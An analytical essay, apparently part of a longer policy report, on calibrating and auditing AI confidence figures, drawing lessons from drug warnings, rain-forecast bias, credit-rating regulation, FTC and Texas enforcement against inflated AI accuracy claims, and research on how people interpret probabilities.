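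Removing a warning can take far more evidence than adding it. In January 2026 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove a warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from the labels of the weight-loss drugs Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound. The labels had carried it since the drugs were approved because of reports about older weight-loss medicines. Drugs of the same class approved for diabetes had no such warning. Before making the request, the FDA pooled data from 91 trials covering 107,910 patients, examined insurance claims from more than 2.2 million people with diabetes, and found no increased risk.

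Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, because ruling out a rare effect takes many patients. The FDA is also still adding warnings, and in November 2026 it required the same class of drugs to carry one about a rare but serious eye condition.

The dispute over hormone therapy for menopause is more heated. In 2002, a study of more than 26,000 women linked two types of hormone pill to strokes, blood clots and breast cancer. Prescriptions fell sharply, even among younger women, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). All oestrogen drugs have since carried a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind. JoAnn Manson, who helped lead the study, said the box "scares everyone away" and thought removing it might draw attention to how the risks differ by age and health.

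HHS announced in November 2025 that the FDA would start removing the warnings. The FDA then approved new labels for six products whose boxed warnings no longer mention heart disease, breast cancer or probable dementia. Three more followed in October 2026. EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) reports that warnings about heart disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere in the prescribing information, so they are now less prominent.

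This is a reasonable way to treat a risk that matters mainly to some patients, but the FDA's procedure was weak. EconoTimes, citing The Guardian, reports that the agency convened no advisory committee and that officials said they could provide the supporting evidence later. Reshma Ramachandran, a health researcher at Yale, warned that broad changes could hide harms from patients who have had hormone-sensitive cancers.

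Companies can also profit when a regulator removes a warning. *Marius Pharmaceuticals backs FDA proposal to revise testosterone therapy warnings* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that a company that sells a testosterone drug supports looser warnings for such drugs. Regulators should therefore publish their evidence when they remove a warning as well as when they add one.

### The wet bias in rain forecasts

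Weather forecasters have a "wet bias" if they overstate the chance of rain. Bickel and Kim's *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* compared 169,163 forecasts by the US television network with observations at 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006. The network's same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated. But when it forecast a 20% chance, its most common same-day figure, rain fell only 5.5% of the time.

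An error like that can be expensive. If the caterer from the first section could protect the same $500 by hiring a tent for $75, hiring would save money on average whenever the chance of rain was above 15%. Over 100 days with a 20% forecast, a caterer who trusted the forecasts would spend $7,500 on tents to prevent about $2,750 in losses.

Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) gives a commercial reason for the bias. People blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but treat unexpected sunshine as good luck. Bruce Rose, a meteorologist at the Weather Channel, told Silver that the company would probably be in trouble if its rain forecasts had no bias.

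Rose also explained the company's methods to Bickel and Kim, who suggest a technical cause. Forecasters adjusted the probabilities indirectly, by changing a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". Software then changed the probabilities as little as possible to match the new description. It appeared to treat all probabilities up to 29% as dry and therefore nearly equivalent. Both explanations could be right, since a company whose viewers tolerate an error has little reason to fix the software behind it.

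The larger study by Bickel and colleagues, with almost 13 million forecasts, makes the commercial explanation look less complete. The table compares next-day forecasts for April to September in the two studies:

| Issuer | Average forecast | How often rain or snow fell |
|---|---|---|
| The Weather Channel, 2005 | 26.2% | 19.8% |
| The Weather Channel, 2009–10 | 22.5% | 21.8% |
| National Weather Service, 2009–10 | 18.9% | 22.0% |
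| CustomWeather, 2009–10 | 26.0% | 32.4% |

(CustomWeather's forecasts covered 24 hours and the others 12, which is why it had more rain to forecast.)

The Weather Channel's average wet bias in the warmer months had nearly disappeared by 2009–10, although the later study covered many more places. In the cooler months it still overstated the chance of rain the next day. Its forecasts averaged 24.8%, while rain or snow fell 21.6% of the time. But it understated the chance of rain three to seven days ahead in both seasons. CustomWeather, which supplies forecasts to other companies, understated the chance of rain however far ahead it forecast.

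The National Weather Service doesn't depend on advertising, but its forecasts had errors too. Three days ahead in the warmer months, it gave rain an average chance of 15.8%, and rain fell 21.9% of the time, though part of that gap arose because the researchers counted its blank forecasts as zero. Its forecasts were still more informative than the Weather Channel's. Its next-day forecasts improved on the base rate by 47% in the cooler months and 36% in the warmer ones, compared with 42% and 33% for the Weather Channel. The Service also did better in the Northeast, where both sets of forecasts covered the same hours.

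### What a one-sided penalty rewards

Suppose a regulator fines the provider of the hospital assistant only for confident errors. Each wrong answer costs $100 multiplied by the square of the stated confidence, so an error costs $81 if the assistant stated 90% and $1 if it stated 10%. Right answers cost nothing. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the assistant states *q*, the expected fine in dollars is

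100 × (1 − p) × q²

The fine is lowest when *q* is zero, no matter how likely the answer is to be right, so the provider's safest policy is to state zero confidence in every answer.

This fine is one of the two terms in the Brier score. The other, *p*(1 − *q*)², penalises doubt about answers that turn out to be right. With both terms, stating honest confidence again gives the lowest expected penalty.

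A regulator might try to compromise by including both halves but counting confident errors ten times as heavily. The expected fine is then lowest when

q = p / (p + 10(1 − p))

The table shows what a provider should state to minimise its fines under each rule:

| True chance of being right | Only errors penalised | Errors count ten times | Both halves count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0% | 83% | 98% |
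| 90% | 0% | 47% | 90% |
| 68% | 0% | 18% | 68% |

Under the compromise, the assistant still ranks its answers correctly, but a doctor who saw 18% would reject an answer that is probably right.

### "Can make mistakes"

Many AI chatbots display a notice saying that they can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The notice costs the provider almost nothing and might help it in court, so providers have much the same reason to use it as drug manufacturers have to add warnings. But the notice is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help users tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Even marking every answer with the chatbot's overall accuracy, such as "92%", would be more informative.

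If the hospital's doctors followed such a notice and spent two minutes checking each of the month's 10,000 answers, they would need 333 hours. If they checked only the answers marked 68%, they would need 67 hours and still find most of the errors.

A general notice is still useful, because new users may not know that a chatbot can invent a fluent, detailed answer. A rule could allow the notice but not count it as disclosing confidence.

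Hedging in every answer has the same flaw. A provider can instruct its model to add "this may not be accurate" or "please consult a professional" to everything it writes, and a test of numerical confidence would miss this. A tester could instead compare the error rates of answers with and without such phrases. If the hospital assistant hedged only on its hard questions, 32% of the hedged answers would be wrong, compared with 2% of the others, so the phrases would be useful. If it hedged on all 10,000, doctors could not use the phrases to decide which answers to check.

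### Penalising understatement too

A disclosure rule should penalise a provider for stating too little confidence as well as too much. If answers marked 60% confident are right 92% of the time, the system should fail the calibration test. The rule should also limit written warnings. Duke wanted the FDA to require regular reviews of the evidence for listed side effects that have no clear causal link to the drug. An AI rule could likewise require providers to drop a standard warning if answers that carry it are no more likely to be wrong than the rest.

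There is still a case for treating missed risks more severely when they could kill or maim someone, and it is strongest when the precaution is easy to take. Using a drip for Phenergan is a small burden compared with losing an arm, so even a small risk justifies a prominent warning. Women who avoid hormone therapy may give up much more. The FDA says that randomised studies found fewer deaths and fractures among women who started it within ten years of menopause. If so, a warning that frightens those women away could itself cause deaths.

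The rule can allow for this by setting different thresholds for action, without distorting the probability. Suppose checking an answer against the original record takes $5 of a doctor's time. If a wrong answer about penicillin causes $5,000 of harm on average, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 0.1%. If a wrong date for a kidney test causes $50 of harm, the threshold is 10%. The doctor would then check nearly every answer about penicillin but only the doubtful ones about dates.

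A regulator could also tolerate more underconfidence than overconfidence on dangerous questions, for example by letting stated confidence be up to 5 points below actual accuracy but only 2 points above it. Providers would probably understate their confidence slightly, but they would fail the test if they understated it by more than 5 points.

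## Who checks the numbers, and what happens when they are false

A confidence figure will stay honest only if somebody keeps comparing it with results and can act when the two diverge. Rain forecasts, credit ratings and drug labels each have a different arrangement for this:

| | Rain forecasts | Credit ratings | Drug labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the outcome data | Public weather stations | Lenders and the agencies, though defaults on public bonds soon become known | The manufacturer during trials, doctors and patients afterwards |
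| Who picks the sample | A written rule covering routine forecasts for set stations | A written rule covering every rating in a class on a set date | The manufacturer designs the trial; afterwards, whoever reports a reaction |
| How soon the truth arrives | Hours to days | One to ten years | Months in a trial, sometimes decades afterwards |
| Who can publish the result | Anyone | The agency, the EU regulator, or anyone who analyses the published histories | The FDA and the manufacturer; outsiders can search the reports but can't calculate a rate from them |

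### Rain forecasts

The National Weather Service sets the rules for checking its forecasts and does the checking itself. Under its 2009 procedures, a local office could exclude a station it considered unrepresentative of its surroundings, which gave the office some room to drop a place where its forecasts did badly. Staff could also compare each forecast with the computer guidance for the same place and time to see whether the forecasters had improved on it.

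The National Weather Service's *Verification* (2022), a later directive, excludes these scores from the criteria for rating individual forecasters. Managers may count an exceptional score towards an award, but they should keep individual results confidential and allow for differences in the weather each forecaster faces. Forecasters therefore have less reason to adjust a probability to protect their own record. Because the agency checks its own forecasts, it can also excuse a bias in them. The directive accepts that deliberately over-forecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, may be justified when missing it would have serious consequences.

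The Service's forecasters stay honest because outsiders can check their work. The Weather Prediction Center, a national office of the Service, has posted monthly charts of its results online, including Brier scores for rain probabilities. Iowa State University runs a free archive of the Service's forecasts and of station readings. Bickel and colleagues scored the Service and two private companies without needing permission, because the forecasts and the rainfall were both public. Outsiders could not score the hospital assistant this way, because its answers and the records behind them are confidential.

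### Rating agencies

US rules require each registered rating agency to publish yearly statistics on how its ratings performed over one, three and ten years. For each class of debt, the agency takes all the ratings it had at the start of the period and reports how many ended at each grade, how many defaulted and how many it withdrew. Without the count of withdrawals, an agency could improve its record by dropping a rating shortly before a default. The rules also set a minimum definition of default, so an agency can't leave out a missed payment by defining default more narrowly.

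SEC staff examine every registered rating agency at least once a year and publish a summary of what they find. They look at whether the agency follows its own methods, how it handles conflicts of interest and how well it supervises its staff, but they do not decide whether its ratings were right. US law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The SEC's penalties reflect this limit. In September 2024, six agencies agreed to pay more than $49 million in total for failing to keep employees' work-related text messages.

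In the EU, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises the agencies and collects their data in a central database. Anyone can use it to calculate default rates by agency, type of borrower and period, instead of relying on the agencies' own tables. But EU law bars ESMA from interfering with the content of ratings. Both systems make the agencies' records public without requiring a particular level of accuracy, which would be hard to set because the grades don't correspond to particular default rates. A law on AI confidence could set a required level because a confidence figure is a probability, but it would have to give the regulator the power to test the figures themselves, which the SEC lacks for ratings.

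### Drug labels

FDA reviewers compare a proposed drug label with the trial data before the drug goes on sale, and can refuse approval until the manufacturer changes the wording. No regulator does this for a credit rating or a rain forecast. Once the drug is on sale, a manufacturer that learns of a serious reaction not listed on the label has 15 days to report it. Doctors and patients may report reactions too, but US law generally doesn't require them to.

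Most adverse drug reactions go unreported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. At that rate, 60 reports would mean about 1,000 reactions. But the rate ranged from 82% to 98% in the middle half of the studies, so 60 reports could mean anything from about 330 reactions to 3,000. The reports also don't include how many people took the drug. The FDA can use them to spot a new reaction, but not to work out how common it is.

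Complaints about an AI system have the same weakness. If the hospital's doctors reported 6% of the assistant's 800 monthly errors, the provider would receive 48 complaints about 10,000 answers and could present this as an error rate of about 0.5%, when the true rate is 8%. A "report a problem" button helps find new kinds of error, but testing a confidence figure requires a random sample of answers.

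Until 2007, the FDA could not order a manufacturer to change the label of an approved drug. It could negotiate or threaten to withdraw approval, which was too drastic for most disputes. It spent more than a year negotiating with Merck over heart risks on the label of the painkiller Vioxx. A law passed in 2007 lets the FDA notify a manufacturer of new safety information and order a label change if the manufacturer doesn't agree to a suitable one. The process takes about three months. A manufacturer that keeps disobeying faces fines of up to $10 million in a single proceeding. A regulator of AI confidence figures would need a similar power, because a provider could otherwise leave a figure on doctors' screens for months after a test had shown it to be wrong.

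### Are ratings only opinions?

Rating agencies long defended themselves in US courts by arguing that ratings are opinions, protected by the First Amendment much like newspaper editorials. On that view, a plaintiff who lost money generally had to prove that the agency knew the rating was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

The rating agencies' free-speech defence worked best for ratings published to the general public. In 1999 a federal appeals court rejected a Colorado school district's claim over a negative comment Moody's published about its bonds, because the district could not identify a provably false statement in it. The defence was less successful for complex securities. In 2009 a federal judge in New York refused to apply it to ratings the agencies provided to a select group of investors in a private sale. In 2014 a California appeals court let the state's public pension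 fund pursue a claim of negligent misrepresentation over ratings on similar investments.

The US Department of Justice avoided the question when it sued S&P in 2013 by mainly attacking S&P's statements that its ratings were objective and independent, rather than the ratings themselves. S&P replied that these statements were "puffery", too vague for anyone to rely on, but the judge rejected the argument. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia. It did not admit breaking the law, but it accepted that concern for its business with issuers had partly determined when it updated its CDO model. Moody's settled similar claims in January 2017 for almost $864 million and acknowledged using a more lenient standard for some securities without telling the public.

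These are large sums, but the agencies paid them eight and ten years after the ratings collapsed. The government also needed internal documents to make both cases, because a letter grade is too imprecise for results to contradict. An AI provider could likewise call "95%" its opinion of one answer, and one wrong answer would not refute it. A rule should therefore also require the provider to state that its answers marked 95% are right about 95% of the time, which is a factual claim that a sample can disprove.

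Liability can also be too strong. In July 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act removed an exemption, so rating agencies became liable as experts if a bond's sale documents quoted their ratings with their consent. The agencies refused consent, and public sales of some asset-backed bonds stopped because SEC rules required their sale documents to disclose ratings. The SEC waived that requirement within days and later made the waiver indefinite. AI providers that faced a lawsuit over every wrong answer marked 95% confident might remove the figures wherever the law let them. Penalties for a poor record over many answers would give them less reason to do so.

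### Pieces Technologies

The closest case to a dispute over AI confidence figures concerns Pieces Technologies, a Dallas firm whose software summarises hospital patients' conditions from their records. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that it had produced a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, and that it guaranteed its low rate by contract. (A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that an AI system generates.)

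The figures that Texas later investigated, "<.001%" and "<1 per 100,000", were a hundred times lower. The software may have improved, since the company had said its rate was falling rapidly, but the lower figures may instead have been a mistake. The 2023 announcement also gave the rate as "<.001", without a percent sign, and adding the sign produces the later claim. A hospital that saw only the advertised rate could not have known which explanation was right.

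Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies on 18 September 2024. His office alleged that the company's advertised rates were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals, at least four of which were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the software had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by then.

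Pieces denied any wrongdoing. In a statement to The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*), it said it had reported its rate accurately and that the agreement did not mention the safety of its products. It had classified errors by severity using its own system because the industry had no common one. That is a fair point, but it also means the firm decided which errors counted as severe.

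Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces paid nothing. Instead, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), it agreed that for five years it would define any measure of its software's output that it advertises and explain how it calculated the measure. It doesn't have to do this if an independent auditor's findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known limits and risks, and must not misrepresent its products' accuracy. Pieces said that the attorney general could cancel the agreement after one year if asked.

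The settlement did not establish whether the advertised rate was true, and checking it would have been a huge task. By the rule of three, supporting a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe errors. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* reports a study in which a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to mark the errors in one AI-generated summary. At that pace, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 people working full time for a year. That estimate may be too high, because a company promoting its error-detection software co-wrote the study and a search for severe errors alone would be quicker. Even at five minutes per summary, checking them would take 25,000 hours.

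The disclosure terms would help a buyer who knows this arithmetic. If a firm disclosed that clinicians had checked 500 summaries and found no severe errors, the buyer could work out that this supports only the claim that the rate is below 0.6%. But the agreement doesn't require a minimum number of checks, and it doesn't require firms to publish the number unless it forms part of the method. A confidence rule should require firms to publish the number of checked answers beside every error rate.

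### Workado and the federal cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has acted against a more easily disproved claim. Workado sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI system had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) alleges that the developers of the underlying model had trained or adjusted it to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text. On non-academic AI-generated text, the tool was right about 53% of the time.

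An exaggeration that large is easy to expose. On 20 such texts, the tool would get about 11 right on average, and a tool with 98% accuracy would score that low less than once in a billion tests. Regulators can therefore police ordinary accuracy claims cheaply, but claims of extreme reliability like the one Pieces made can survive for years because testing them is too expensive.

The FTC's final order, approved 3–0, forbids Workado to advertise the effectiveness of its detection tools unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. The proposed version also required the company to describe that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. Neither version included a fine. Because the order puts the burden of proof on the seller, the FTC doesn't have to measure the accuracy of each new product. A confidence rule could likewise put the burden on the provider.

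The FTC's AI cases in 2026 have mostly concerned what products do, or how much money customers can make with them:

- Growth Cave said its software would automate "nearly 100%" of setting up an online course, but users had to do much of the work by hand, according to DLA Piper (2026).
- Air AI accepted a ban on selling business opportunities and an $18 million judgment over claims about earnings and refunds. CFO Dive reports that its operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest.
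- Cox Media Group and two other firms must pay $930,000 in total under orders that the FTC (2026) finalised in August. They had sold a marketing service that supposedly listened to conversations through smart devices, and it did not.

A policy statement that the FTC (2026) proposed in July is more relevant to confidence figures. It mainly concerns companies that secretly steer their systems' answers towards ideological goals. But DiResta (2026) points out in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that, under the statement, wrong answers don't necessarily break the law, but misrepresenting how likely they are can be deception. On that reading, a provider that knowingly displayed 95% on answers that are right 80% of the time could already be breaking federal law. A provider that displayed no figure could be breaking it only if it misled users in some other way.

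The proposal could also expose state laws to legal challenges. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC argues that federal law overrides conflicting state laws, including those that push companies to alter their systems' outputs in ways users don't expect. A state law that required a confidence figure should be safer than most because it would leave the answer unchanged. But if the state fined providers heavily for confident errors, providers could argue that the law was pressing them to change their answers too.

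### Can a US law compel a confidence figure?

The First Amendment does not protect false or misleading advertising, so governments can punish a company fairly freely for publishing a false confidence figure. They have less freedom to require a company to publish a confidence figure at all.

The main precedent is the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*. A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose that possibility. Under the test from that decision, a government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Some courts accept other goals, such as informing buyers. A requirement that fails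 the test faces much stricter review. The government then usually has to show at least that the rule directly serves an important goal and restricts speech no more than necessary.

Later decisions have narrowed the kinds of statement that governments can require. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled against California's required notices for pregnancy clinics, partly because one of them was about abortion, which the Court considered controversial. In 2023 a federal appeals court struck down a required cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because most of the agencies that had studied the chemical disagreed with the warning. The same appeals court ruled in 2024 that California probably could not make online companies write reports on how their services might harm children, because this forced them to give opinions on a disputed matter.

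A calibration record should have the best chance of surviving a legal challenge because it states a fact about the product, such as "Auditors checked 1,000 answers marked 90%, and 870 were right." The confidence figure beside a new answer is more vulnerable because it is a prediction, which a provider could call a compelled opinion. The government could reply that the provider chooses the figure and the method and has to report only its own estimate. That reply would be much weaker if a regulator made the provider display a figure the provider disputed. The rule could instead let the provider show its own figure beside the audited record.

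Restricting the duty to questions that adjudicators can settle from agreed evidence also makes it easier to test and to defend in court. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue on behalf of a digital rights group that the government may not install itself as the "arbiter of truth". They are objecting to the FTC's proposal, but the same objection would apply if officials decided which answers about politics or religion were correct. It has little force when clinicians decide whether a patient's record lists an allergy.

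The burden on providers could also be a problem. In the 2018 case, the Court objected that some clinics would have had to print a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages in their advertisements. A two-digit figure takes up far less room, but checking thousands of answers is expensive for a small provider. The number of answers a provider must check could therefore depend on how widely hospitals use the system and how much harm its errors can do.

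### Choosing an auditor for AI

A public body, a private firm or the deployer could check the figures, and each has a different weakness.

A public body doesn't need the provider's business, and it can compare systems across many hospitals to find patterns that a single hospital would miss. German supervisors might have found such patterns if they had compared banks' estimates for the same borrower. But a public body would need clinicians, access to confidential records and a budget, which a legislature could cut. It may also be so slow that a provider could replace its model several times before the first test results came out.

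An accredited firm can hire specialists faster. The risk is that the provider chooses and pays the firm, as issuers do with rating agencies. The Pieces agreement has this weakness, since it lets the company hire its own auditor as an alternative to disclosure. Accreditation would keep out incompetent auditors but would not stop a competent one from favouring a client.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested a remedy. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experiment, the regulator randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that these auditors were about 80% less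 likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and that the plants reduced their pollution. The regulator made all the changes together, and later added bonuses for accuracy, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The Dodd-Frank Act had required the SEC to study a similar system for assigning rating agencies to structured bonds, but the SEC never adopted one.

The deployer already has the questions, answers and records, so its own checks cost the least and reflect real use. But it may want high figures, for the reasons that apply to insurers and private ratings, and it may own part of the provider. Fierce Healthcare reports that two health systems were prominent investors in the $25 million that Pieces raised about a week before the settlement.

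A combination would avoid the worst of these weaknesses. The hospital would keep the records, the regulator would draw a random sample from them, and an accredited firm, paid from a fund that all providers contributed to, would judge the answers. The regulator would then have other clinicians repeat a small part of the work. If the firm had wrongly passed 5% of the answers, 200 random repeats would include at least one of those mistakes in all but about one in 28,000 audits. If it had wrongly passed 1%, they would include none about 13% of the time, so a regulator worried about very high confidence figures would need more repeats. At five minutes an answer, 200 repeats take about 17 hours.

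## Getting the number read and used

An accurate confidence figure is useful only if somebody reads it and acts differently because of it. Experiments with weather forecasts suggest that people make better decisions when given a probability, though they still neglect small risks worth acting on. Drug warnings have a worse record. Doctors ignored some and may have overreacted to others.

### How people read a 30% chance of rain

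In autumn 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. About two thirds of New Yorkers chose the correct answer, that it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, but only a fifth to a third did in the other cities. Most Europeans preferred "30% of the time", followed by "30% of the region". A few people thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain. Susan Joslyn, a psychologist quoted in the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), describes the same confusion with time and area.

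Familiarity with rain probabilities did not explain much. New Yorkers had seen them since 1965 and understood them best, but in the other four cities, understanding did not increase with exposure. Dutch forecasts had included the probabilities since 1975, while the mass media in Athens never had. The Dutch weather service's website explained the percentages partly as the forecaster's certainty and partly as the number of regions that would get wet.

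The misreadings hardly affected what people said they would do. On average, those who understood the forecast would take an umbrella on an hour's errand once the chance of rain reached 56%, compared with 54% for the "time" group and 51% for the "region" group. But a mistake about an umbrella usually does little harm. Gigerenzer and colleagues also describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought they would have a problem in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. Patients seemed less anxious when he said instead that three to five of every ten patients had such a problem.

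People can misread an AI system's confidence figure in the same way. A doctor who sees "90%" on a summary may think that 90% of its statements are right, when the provider means that nine in ten such summaries contain no errors.

### Do people decide better with a probability?

LeClerc tested this with a game in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), a dissertation from Joslyn's laboratory. Students managed a company that kept a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 simulated days they saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and could spend $1,000 on salt. If they didn't and it froze, they paid a $6,000 penalty. They could win a few real dollars by managing the budget well.

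Salting pays on average whenever the chance of freezing is above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. LeClerc compared each student's choices with that policy, using expected costs so that lucky gambles didn't count. The table covers the students who saw the more accurate forecasts first:

| What the student saw | Average cost per day above the best policy |
|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 |
| Temperature, with advice to salt or not | $293 |
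| Temperature, with the percentage chance of freezing | $223 |
| Temperature, with the chance as "20 out of 100 days like this" | $205 |

Both kinds of probability clearly beat the plain forecast, but the advice did not, even though it applied the 17% rule perfectly and following it would have led to no excess cost. In a second experiment, explaining the arithmetic behind the advice made no measurable difference to costs.

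Among students who saw the less accurate forecasts first, the advantage of the probabilities disappeared and did not return when the forecasts improved. If a provider launches with poor confidence figures, doctors may therefore keep ignoring them after it has fixed them, which is a good reason to require the calibration test before release.

Seeing probabilities also made some decisions worse. On days with a 17–23% chance of freezing, when salting was worthwhile, students who saw the percentage left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. Hardly anyone worked out the chance of freezing at which salting became worthwhile. Of the 155 students who saw a probability in either form, only two described comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. Among those who said they had used a percentage as their cut-off, the average was about 31%. A doctor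 could easily make the same mistake with an AI answer marked 95%, because a 5% chance of error looks negligible until the doctor considers how much harm the error would do.

LeClerc's third experiment gave students the probability and the advice together. Their expected costs were $1,034 a day with percentages and $1,054 with frequencies, compared with $1,121 for the plain forecast. No group in that experiment saw the probability alone, so it can't show what the advice added, though LeClerc calls the result compelling evidence for combining the two. Students given both still failed to salt on more than half of the days when the probability was just above the threshold. The main reason to add advice is that people don't calculate thresholds for themselves.

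### False alarms

A low confidence figure serves as an alarm, and most such alarms will be false. When the hospital assistant marks an answer 68%, a doctor who checks it will find nothing wrong about two times in three, so doctors may stop checking.

Tornado warnings are the best-studied case outside the laboratory. About three quarters of US warnings are false alarms, with no tornado following in the warned area. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across places with different false-alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and injuries 14–32% higher. The study controlled for other influences but did not measure how people responded to warnings.

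For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 households within weeks of 17 weather events. They estimated that people in a county with a false-alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher had 18% lower odds of taking any protective action. Yet people's impressions of how often false alarms happened bore little relation to the true ratio. Nearly two thirds rated them as very rare, in places where more than half of warnings were usually false. People may respond to their experience of false alarms without being able to report it accurately, or the counties may have differed in some other way. Only 11% of the sampled households took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution.

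*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, found no such effect in a survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action, and those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report acting. Of those surveyed, 58% agreed that after a false alarm they would be more likely to follow future warnings, though 44% also agreed that they would be more critical of them. The study relied on people's memories and intentions, and people may overstate how readily they act. Its estimate of the actual ratio's effect was also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The dispute remains open, but it would be unwise to design a hospital system on the assumption that false alarms are harmless.

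Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of computerised prescribing in 2006 and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many overrides were sensible, because many of the alerts were irrelevant. In laboratory tasks where no more than half the alarms were valid, most participants ignored many of them, but they ignored far fewer when they could check whether each alarm was genuine. Linking a doubtful AI answer to the relevant page of the patient's record would let doctors check it.

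### Side effects in words and numbers

Most readers think that "common" on a European drug label means far more than its official range of 1% to 10% of patients. In 2004 Knapp, Raynor and Berry told 120 heart patients about two side effects of the statins they were taking. Half of them read words and the other half read percentages:

| Side effect | Stated frequency | Average estimate after reading the word | Average estimate after reading the number |
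|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation | "Common", or 2.5% | 34% | 8% |
| Pancreatitis | "Rare", or 0.04% | 18% | 2% |

People given the numbers didn't estimate accurately either, but most of the exaggeration disappeared. Medical training does little to stop people misreading the verbal labels. When Ziegler and colleagues surveyed German doctors, pharmacists and lawyers in 2013, the typical answer for "common" was 60%, and fewer than one doctor in twenty gave a figure in the official range. An AI system that labelled answers "probably correct" would leave each doctor to decide what percentage that meant.

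Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch tried to replace such words with a one-page table, the drug facts box. It compares trial patients who took the drug with those who didn't, on both benefits and side effects. In two randomised trials published in 2009, about 450 US adults saw advertisements for a pair of drugs. Some got the box with each advertisement, and the others got the usual page of small print.

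In one trial, people were asked to choose between two heartburn drugs with similar side effects, one much more effective than the other. Of those given the box, 68% said they would choose the more effective drug, compared with 31% of those without it. In the second trial, 72% of people with the box correctly stated how much a statin reduced risk, compared with 9% without it. Most people in the comparison group overestimated the benefit, often by a factor of ten or more. The choices were hypothetical, and nobody had to persuade a doctor or pay for the medicine. Still, few other disclosure formats have shown so large an effect in a randomised trial.

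The FDA did not adopt the box, although its advisers on risk communication recommended it in 2009. The 2010 health-care law required the government to decide within a year whether to mandate something similar, but in 2011 the government said it needed at least three more years for research. The FDA's 2023 proposal for a standard one-page patient leaflet did not require the box's figures.

### Boxed warnings

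Boxed warnings usually include a specific instruction for the doctor. Wagner and colleagues (2006) checked whether doctors followed such instructions, using the records of about 930,000 members of ten US health plans. Doctors rarely prescribed pregnant women drugs that had a boxed warning against use in pregnancy. But when a warning called for a laboratory test before treatment, half of the cases had no test on record.

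Cisapride, a heartburn drug, shows how little a stronger warning can achieve. It could cause fatal heart rhythms in patients with certain conditions or taking certain other medicines. In 1998 the FDA strengthened the boxed warning, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors. Smalley and colleagues (2000) found that the share of users who should not have been taking the drug was 26%, 30% and 60% at three sites in the year before, and 24%, 28% and 58% in the year after. The manufacturer stopped general sales in 2000.

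People did react to the warning on antidepressants, but perhaps in the wrong way. In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. The FDA ordered a boxed warning and asked doctors to watch young patients closely in the first weeks. Morrato and colleagues later found that follow-up visits did not become more frequent.

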